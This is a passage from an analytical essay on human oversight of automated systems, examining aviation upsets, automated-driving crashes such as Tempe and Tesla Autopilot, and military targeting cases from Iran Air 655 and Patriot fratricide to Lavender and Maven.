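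The crew could feel the aircraft pitch down, but they had no earlier sign of a fault, and neither account records what they thought was happening. A pilot in cruise might just have time to take hold of the controls in four or five seconds. The autopilot stayed engaged throughout and recovered the aircraft first. The crew then diverted to Tampa.

The suspected component was the elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which helps move the surfaces that raise or lower the nose and roll the aircraft. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Such radiation can flip a single digit in a computer's memory. The warning covered about 6,000 jets (Kammel and Philip, 2025, *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*). EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next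 passenger flight. For many aircraft this meant returning to an earlier version of the software.

Officials have been more cautious than Airbus about the cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued in July 2026, still calls an ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention solar radiation. The BEA's notice says the upset probably happened as one ELAC took over from another, which does not rule out corrupted data as the reason for the switch. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus allege that the airline already knew of a recurring fault during such switches, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. No court has tested that claim, and the NTSB has not published a final finding.

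The fault could have caused something worse than the 100-foot drop. In EASA's worst case, an uncommanded movement would have exceeded the aircraft's structural limits, and no pilot could have undone the damage afterwards. The only effective protection was to correct the computers beforehand. Because the affected aircraft shared the software, one remedy could fix them all.

### What being in command meant

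A lawyer who says that the pilot was in command may mean only that the pilot had the legal right to decide. A safety engineer also needs to know whether the aircraft would have responded to his commands and whether he could have worked out what to do in time.

A firm push on the thrust levers at 500 feet would have saved the Asiana 777, and the crew had about 15 seconds after passing that height before the situation became plainly dangerous. The Air France A330 would also have responded for some time after the stall began if the pilot had lowered the nose and kept it down. Both crews had authority over their aircraft but did not understand what was happening. It seems fair to hold them partly responsible, since an attentive pilot could have seen the low airspeed at San Francisco, and other crews kept control when their speed readings failed. But their employers had given them little practice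 at the hand-flying they needed.

Being in command meant much less for the Lion Air crew. They could counter each movement of the stabiliser, but to prevent the next one they had to identify the right procedure amid several alarms, with no description of the software causing the movements. The Ethiopian crew had better information but found that the prescribed remedy no longer worked at their speed. Pilots have little power to overrule the computer if they must first diagnose the fault correctly within seconds and then turn a wheel that may be too stiff to move. Calling these pilots the final authority would make them what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", people who take the blame for a system they had little control over.

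These accidents do not all support giving the computer more authority. Extending the 777's low-speed protection to hold mode might have saved Asiana 214, but MCAS needed less power and a second sensor. Boeing's corrected version compares two sensors, activates once per event and can be overpowered by the pilot. Air France 447 is harder to classify, because the computers' authority ended when they lost the data it depended on.

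### Crashes that did not happen

Accident files leave out flights on which the crew noticed a problem and dealt with it. The Lion Air flight on the evening before the same aircraft crashed would probably have been left out too if the crash had not followed. Nobody investigates flights that land uneventfully because an automatic system held the speed or because two crews obeyed a collision-avoidance command.

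Accident files record the crashes that automation causes but not the ones it prevents, which can make automation look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a fleet would have 100 crashes without automation, and that automation prevents 90 of them but causes five new ones. Crashes fall from 100 to 15, yet someone who reads only the accident files will find that automation caused a third of the crashes. Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators know which display labels mattered, while the pilots had to watch all of them.

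After the Asiana inquiry, Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said that designers had created "new error types that can be even more serious" than those they wanted to avoid, according to GBH's *NTSB* (2014). But he also said that "Automation has made aviation safer", as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reported.

The long-run record supports him on safety. Airbus publishes accident statistics that sort jet airliners into four generations, mostly by cockpit technology. The averages below are approximate and cover 1958 to the late 2010s.

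| Generation | Examples | Technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Boeing 707, Douglas DC-8 | Early jets with dials and basic autopilots | 3.0 |
| Second | Boeing 727, early 747s | Better autopilots and autothrottles | 0.9 |
| Third | Boeing 757, Boeing 737-800 | Screens and flight management computers | 0.3 |
| Fourth | Airbus A320 and A330, Boeing 777 | Electronic controls that resist stalls and other dangerous manoeuvres | 0.1 |

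Automation doesn't account for the whole thirtyfold fall. Engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training improved over the same decades, and most Boeing 707 flights took place before those improvements. The airlines that can afford new aircraft may also maintain them better. Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison, since almost everything it sells belongs to the fourth generation. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that automation has made flying more dangerous overall. They come from flights on which pilots and computers worked together, so they don't show that the computers would do as well alone.

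An average for a generation can also hide one bad design. The 737 MAX, which Airbus places in the third generation, had made about 500,000 flights and had two fatal crashes when regulators grounded it in March 2019. That is a rate of four per million flights, slightly worse than the first jets. With only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly have been from 0.5 to 14 per million, but even 0.5 is above the third generation's average.

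## Road crashes under driving automation

A driver who supervises an automated car has no co-pilot and often only a few seconds to act. Uber's test operators were better prepared than most drivers, with at least three weeks of training, including practice with pedestrians stepping into the road. On 18 March 2018, one of them was in the driver's seat of an automated Volvo in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed a woman crossing the road.

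### Tempe, second by second

The car was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route, travelling about 44 miles per hour at night on a dry, lit road. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The table combines the software's log with video of the operator, both from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

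| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Software's prediction or action | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Looking down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and driving along the next lane | Looking down |
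| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held off braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
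| 0.02 | | | Turned the wheel |

Each time the software relabeled the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It then treated her as stationary or as moving along the lane like the other traffic. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, whom they encountered routinely. The software therefore tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of the car.

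Uber's design restricted what the software could do once it detected the danger. If avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 0.71 g, the software waited one second, without warning the operator, so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms. After that, it could brake hard only if this would still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

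Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

These restrictions made sense only if the operator would almost always step in. Boeing had made the same assumption about pilots when it designed MCAS.

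The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the drive. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same section of road, without incident.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking. The lower figure is slightly low, because it is the time to impact minus the car's full stopping time, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Drivers in simulators take about two to four seconds to resume control, but an alert prompts most of them, while this operator would have had to notice the woman without one.

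The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor oversight and weak measures against complacency contributed. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That seems too kind to her, since she was watching television rather than dividing her attention sensibly between necessary tasks. But Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times, so she had little reason from experience to expect trouble.

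Uber could have predicted that some operators would stop watching the road. The previous autumn, it had replaced its two-person crews with single operators. It filmed them but seldom checked the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

The operator deserves part of the blame, because an attentive person in her seat would probably have prevented the crash or reduced its force. But only she was held criminally responsible. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. When Uber ran a later version of its software on a simulation of the same scene, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

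### Autopilot and hazards in plain view

Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it. The road-safety regulator NHTSA began investigating it in 2021 after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier crashes. Fortune (2022) reported that, in the cases with video, drivers should have been able to see those vehicles for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the crash. In many cases, drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the collision.

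By August 2023 the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) excludes 377 of these from its main findings because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash, or the evidence was unclear. Most of the others followed one of these patterns:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, and 14 people died.
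- In 145, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road.
- In 111, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

The accidental switch-offs look like mode errors by drivers who turned the wheel slightly too hard. Of the 55 such crashes the agency studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

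For 109 of the frontal crashes, the agency could measure how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 with at least ten seconds, and for less than two seconds in only eight. Yet in 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

Most of these drivers had time to act, though probably less than the figures suggest, because a driver can see a stopped fire engine from far away without knowing that the car will fail to brake for it. If she sees it eight seconds before impact and expects Autopilot to start braking four seconds before impact, she has only four seconds left when she notices that the car isn't braking. On Victor's test track, more than a quarter of drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle.

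The figures also can't be used to estimate *c*, the share of errors that supervisors correct, because the file omits drivers who braked in time.

The stronger evidence against Tesla came from comparing its design with other manufacturers' designs. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with automation that they could use in a wide range of conditions. Drivers crashed even though they were satisfying Autopilot's checks on their attention. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while the other systems the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed. Tesla's design could therefore discourage drivers from getting involved while Autopilot was on.

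In the notice closing its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Tesla had recalled all its models with any version of Autopilot in December 2023, accepting that the system's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances. The remedy was a software update that added warnings and checks. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the update was adequate.

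Other manufacturers' systems have also missed stationary vehicles. The NTSB investigated two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stopped cars on motorways at night. Three people died. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads and uses a camera to check that they are watching. The crashes show that a driver-monitoring camera does not guarantee a timely response, though two cases are too few to show how well it works overall.

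### Sudden moves and blinded cameras

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also handles junctions and city streets but is still level 2. Because it makes more of the driving decisions, it can create a hazard, whereas the typical frontal crash on Autopilot involved a failure to respond to an existing one.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by cars under driving automation, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In some, the car reportedly stopped at a red light and then drove into the junction before the light changed. In others, it entered a lane of oncoming traffic, sometimes with little notice to the driver.

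A driver waiting at a red light has nothing to correct until the car moves, and may then have only a moment to brake. The agency is therefore asking whether drivers had enough warning and time to supervise the system. If they did not, even an attentive driver might have crashed.

Many of the reports are complaints from drivers, who may be mistaken or prefer to blame the car. But several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. Tesla has since taken action there. Ott (2026) reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the agency was investigating 62 complaints by December.

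A separate inquiry concerns glare, dust and other conditions that obscure the cameras' view. Full Self-Driving relies on cameras alone, so Tesla added software to detect when they are impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that an updated version of the system might have affected three of the nine crashes.

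In March 2026 the agency upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* notes that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. The alleged fault is serious in a supervised system because a driver who sees glare can't tell how badly it affects the camera.

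### A foot on the accelerator

Drivers can also cause a crash by overriding the car. In 2019 the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, reached for a phone he had dropped. His foot was on the accelerator, which stopped Autopilot from braking. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend.

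In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. The verdict shows that a court can divide responsibility between a careless driver and the company whose design made carelessness more dangerous. The percentages reflect the jury's judgement of blame and don't measure how much each party's conduct raised the chance of the crash.

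The crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 involved a much clearer override. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) is a preliminary account based partly on data from the car, a 2025 Tesla Model 3. The driver engaged Full Self-Driving on a residential street with a 30-mile-per-hour limit, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Where the street ended, the car continued straight at more than 70 miles per hour and crashed into a house, killing a person inside.

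Fortune (2026) wrote that the finding suggested the software was not to blame. But the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the pedal data do not show why the driver pressed so hard. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, he told police he had passed out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that police noted he was not drunk. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to the local news site Covering Katy.

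If the preliminary account is right, the driver had final authority and killed a woman by pressing the accelerator. A car that prevented him from accelerating towards a house might have saved her, whatever his reason for pressing the pedal. But the same safeguard could be dangerous if the software misread the scene while a driver was trying to avoid a lorry. One crash cannot show which situation is more common.

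### A car with nobody to stop it

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over. That would have been sensible after a minor side impact, but it dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

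An engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. A person in the driver's seat could probably have limited this failure, even without being able to prevent the first impact. However, the other car had a human driver, who fled.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds after a collision. California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. Investigators can learn a lot from an automated car's recordings, but they need the company to provide them.

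NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says that the Cybercabs Tesla put into commercial service in Austin on 3 September lack permanently attached conventional controls such as pedals and a steering wheel. Passengers therefore cannot press an accelerator, as the driver did in Katy, but they also cannot grab the wheel if the car makes a mistake. The agency is examining how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal safety standards.

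### Why crash reports cannot give a rate

Crash investigators can often establish the order of events, and sometimes what would have happened if one event had been different. The Tempe log shows that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the braking tests show that an attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. Investigators have more difficulty establishing what a driver believed. The operator said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records contradicted her.

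Neither kind of finding shows how often such crashes happen. To calculate a rate, a researcher needs a reasonably complete count of crashes and the distance driven with the system on. Tesla receives data mostly on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. NHTSA found that airbags went off in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police in the United States in 2021, so Tesla may never learn of many of the others. In the low-visibility inquiry, the agency also thought limitations in Tesla's internal data could have led to under-reporting.

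The number of fatal crashes involving a driving system means little without the distance driven. If a system had been in use in 29 fatal crashes, the number in NHTSA's Autopilot review, over one billion miles, its rate would be more than twice the American average of about 12 fatal crashes per billion miles. Over ten billion miles, it would be about a quarter of the average. Both distances are invented for illustration. Even with the right distance, the comparison would not be fair, because drivers use such systems heavily on motorways, which have fewer fatal crashes per mile than other roads.

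Comparing manufacturers by their number of reports is also misleading, because most of Tesla's competitors learn about crashes mainly from customers and may miss more of them than Tesla does. NHTSA did not think this fully explained the difference between Tesla and the others, but it relied on the details of the crashes as well as the counts.

The system may also have had little to do with a crash that happened while it was on. US rules require manufacturers to report certain crashes if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The Katy crash can therefore count as one involving Full Self-Driving even though the driver had overridden it. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in November and noted that the federal records were redacted, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether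 the system contributed to a crash.

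## Weapons: air-defence errors and AI-assisted targeting

Unlike drivers of automated cars, who can look through the windscreen, air-defence crews can seldom see the aircraft they are judging, so they rely on radar, radio codes and one another. In 1988 an American warship shot down an airliner that the ship's computers had tracked correctly, and in 2003 American missile batteries destroyed two allied aircraft that the batteries' computers had misidentified as missiles. More recently, armies have begun to use software to find and rank targets well before anyone fires.

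### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off towards the ship from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later, two of the cruiser's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar and computers that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles to them. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the system's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The table gives distances in nautical miles.

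| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New aircraft 47 miles away, sending a code that any aircraft can use | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, climbing through 6,160 feet, same code | An operator saw a military code and announced a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters that it was an F-14; one officer suggested an airliner |
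| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain held his fire, although he had planned to shoot at 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, an officer began to report that it was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, still climbing | Fired; several operators later recalled 6,000 to 8,000 feet |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. Ships query an aircraft by radio, and its transponder answers with a code, a method known as *identification friend or foe* (IFF). The investigators thought the mistake happened like this:

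1. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it took off and queried it with a separate device.
2. The device kept listening at the distance he had first set. It did not follow the airliner towards the ship, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds.
3. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas may have answered, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried its reply to the ship.
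4. The operator took this code for the airliner's. The crew associated it with Iranian F-14s.

Aegis itself never attached the military code to the airliner.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude as it changed, so an officer had to read it from a small display on a console. The man who reported the descent had such a display, and it would have shown the airliner climbing. The investigators suggested that he, or those listening, had confused altitude with distance, which was decreasing. They also thought that stress might have made him unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected.

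The captain's adviser on air defence had the same information in front of him. He passed on the report without checking it because, he testified, he "reacted to people" he had found reliable. During the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, officers had compared the alarm with other sensors. The adviser on the Vincennes could have made a similar comparison with a glance or two.

The crew's memories were also unreliable. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet. It did pass through that height, but 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

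### A bad display or a mistrusted computer

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) presents the Vincennes as a case of people failing to trust a correct computer. In their account, the Navy had taught its crews to favour human judgement, and Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) instead blames a poor interface. The display gave no rate of climb, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads during a battle.

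The Navy's investigation does not fully support either view. Admiral William Crowe, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had no correct identification to reject. There is also little sign that the crew distrusted the system's altitude figures; the adviser listened to a colleague instead of reading them.

The criticism of the interface is more convincing. If the query device had followed the airliner, the operator would probably not have seen the military code, and if the large screens had shown altitude, the captain could have seen the climb himself. The investigators recommended changing both. But the lack of a rate-of-climb reading can't fully explain the error, because anyone who looked twice at the small display would have seen the altitude rise.

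The investigators said that Aegis "functioned as designed", but its designers had not made the most useful facts easy to see in a fight. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the leaked findings blamed the sailors rather than the system, which is too sharp a contrast. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, said the Navy would modify the displays and give operators psychological tests.

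It is uncertain whether a correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted that altitude alone would have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The investigators wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis.

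He had other reasons to fire. The aircraft was flying towards him from a military airfield during a battle and had not answered repeated warnings, and intelligence reports had predicted an attack that weekend. He had only about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to shoot.

The captain of another American ship, USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft no threat because it would not pass close to his ship and was emitting no fighter radar signals. However, the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying towards it. The comparison suggests that a less burdened crew could have assessed the aircraft better, but it can't show that the officers of the Sides would have done so on the Vincennes.

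### Patriots in Iraq

The computer on the Vincennes provided correct data, but the crew did not act on it. In Iraq in 2003, crews of the Patriot, an American ground-based air-defence system, acted on incorrect computer classifications.

A British Tornado with a crew of two was returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how an American battery came to shoot it down:

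1. The Patriot's computer classified targets by their flight path and other features, including whether they answered IFF queries. It used broad criteria to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, because many countries make them. The Tornado fitted these criteria as it began to descend.
2. The battery queried it and got no answer. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew did not know about.
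3. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler kind of query, which all coalition aircraft could answer.
4. A symbol on the radar screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery. The soldiers had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Both airmen died.

If the soldiers had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed. The British investigators found that the soldiers had followed their rules for self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. Cummings says Patriot operators have only ten seconds to veto a computer's decision, but the British figure of about one minute is the better guide here because it comes from an inquiry into this particular shot.

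People made the decision to launch. The British report says the battery was operating "autonomously", but this means it was partly cut off from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through another battery.

On 2 April a Patriot destroyed an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The pilot, Nathan White, was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the pilot then bombed the Patriot's radar.

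Patriot crews approved each shot in semi-automatic mode ("in the loop") and could only veto shots in automatic mode ("on the loop"). Kahn and her co-authors cite 2002 Army guidance that made automatic mode the default because ballistic missiles leave so little time. But they note that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives a different account of the F/A-18 in his book *Army of None* (2018). He writes that the crew ordered their launchers to be ready but did not order them to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If he is right, the error occurred both with a crew in the loop, in the case of the Tornado, and with a crew on the loop, in the case of the F/A-18.

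Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on his more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on Army air defences. He argues that the Army automated much of the crews' job without training them well enough to supervise the automation, so they came to trust it uncritically. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher's conclusion that in such a crew "control responsibility is ceded to the machine", although a person still presses the button.

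The crew that shot down the Tornado may not have shown automation bias, because they had little evidence against the computer's classification. They had no full picture of the airspace, and the aircraft had not answered their queries. Their best reason for doubt was that Iraq was firing so few missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights and only nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the defended areas.

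The Patriots engaged all nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. They shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights, but two of their 11 targets (18 per cent) were friendly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, friendly aircraft would have been 0.2 per cent of the targets. A crew that trusts every missile symbol may therefore do well in a heavy attack but badly in a war with few missiles.

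The board concluded that the largely automatic protocol was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to the war the crews were fighting, and recommended giving operators more control. It also wanted the military to fix the encrypted IFF, which had already performed badly in many exercises. Better identification would help without slowing the crews down. More deliberation might have saved the Tornado, but it could leave too little time to fire at a real missile.

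### Lavender, the Gospel and a twenty-second check

An air-defence crew judges an aircraft that is already approaching, whereas Israel has used two programs to produce lists of targets to attack in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks individuals as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham described the programs in 2023 and 2024 for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew website Local Call.

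Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. A sample check had reportedly found it wrong about 10 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

If Lavender marks a male teacher as a fighter, a reviewer who checks only that the target is male will approve him, even after an hour's review. At an error rate of 10 per cent, a list of 37,000 would wrongly include about 3,700 people. This check could remove the women among them but almost none of the men. The sources do not claim that the army attacked everyone on the list.

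The Israeli army denied the main claims in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Later reporting contradicts part of this denial. In April 2024 the Guardian described footage of a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer explained how his unit had used machine learning to find members of Hamas. He also said people made the decisions. In December 2024 the Washington Post described Lavender as a machine-learning tool that scores how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group.

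These reports make it hard to accept that Lavender was only a database, but they don't show that reviews usually lasted 20 seconds. Analysts could also have rushed their reviews despite a rule requiring an independent examination. The army could settle much of the dispute by releasing records of how long analysts spent on each target and how many they rejected.

Reviewers may be short of time when they use the Gospel, the Israeli army's targeting system. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said in 2023 that the system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year. With 700 times as many proposals, an army must hire many more analysts or give each proposal less attention. Those analysts, unlike the West Point cadets, also see the software's answer before forming their own.

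### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States used a broader program, the Maven Smart System, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven, made by Palantir, combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that Maven can also identify and rank targets and recommend which unit should attack and with what weapon. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system.

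Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven had replaced "eight or nine systems" that commanders used to consult. Commanders could now select a target and a way to attack it by clicking on a screen. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that this condenses hours or days of planning into minutes.

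According to the White House, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is about one every four minutes, but this pace did not by itself force the military to rush its reviews, because many people can review targets at the same time and analysts had prepared many fixed targets long before the war. If each target needed an hour of one reviewer's time, about 43 people working eight-hour shifts could have kept up.

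Officials say that people approve the targets, and neither Klare nor Albergotti reports a strike that Maven launched by itself. Less is known about what approval involves. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, warned of "short-circuiting critical human review", and Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House feared that approval could become a formality. Neither claimed to have measured how often reviewers accept bad recommendations.

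### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Albergotti puts the death toll at more than 150 and Klare at over 170, most of them children. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, including 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The New York Times, citing officials, reported that an ongoing American investigation had found the United States responsible.

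Nobody has established that AI caused the strike. Preliminary findings attributed it to outdated information. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in the same compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. American target data still listed the site as military.

Former officials and other sources told Albergotti that people were at fault. They thought the site had probably come from a list the military had compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike and could have asked for software to compare old and new images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did.

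Klare describes the preliminary assessment differently, saying that the site ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. Yet he also calls AI's role unclear and cites officials who told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Both accounts could be partly right if Maven drew on the older list and repeated a mistake already in its data.

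In July CNN reported a more serious failure, according to a summary in The New Arab. Three sources said the Pentagon's own target-development platform had carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials had ignored them for "expediency". Another source said a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but that its findings never reached the target database.

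If these reports hold, the people who formally approved the target did not catch an error that was already in the data. Adding more reviewers might not have helped, because people who check a target only against the same file share its mistakes, much as computers running the same program share its faults. If the file lists a school as a barracks, they will all approve the target. To catch the error, someone has to check a source outside the file, such as a new photograph or the Iranian business listings in which Reuters found the school.

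Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. It might well have noticed a new fence if someone had asked it to compare the images. But a program that relied on the old database would have made the same mistake as the people, and CNN's sources suggest that, besides detecting the changes, somebody had to enter them in the database and act on the warning.

The officers on the Vincennes and in the Patriot battery thought they had to fire within minutes to save themselves. In the school strike, commanders may have wanted to hit many sites at once before Iran could respond, but the school could not move. They could have left a doubtful building until someone had checked it, and even a mistaken veto would have done little harm.

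### What outsiders can check

The Vincennes is the best documented of these cases because the Navy recovered the ship's tapes and published much of its investigation. But censors removed names and many passages, and the system had not recorded what the captain and two senior officers looked at on their screens. Iran held the wreckage, and the investigators were themselves American officers.

Crowe's first public statements were also wrong. He said the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Four years later, he acknowledged the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired, although the crew had said in their warnings to the airliner that the ship was in international waters.

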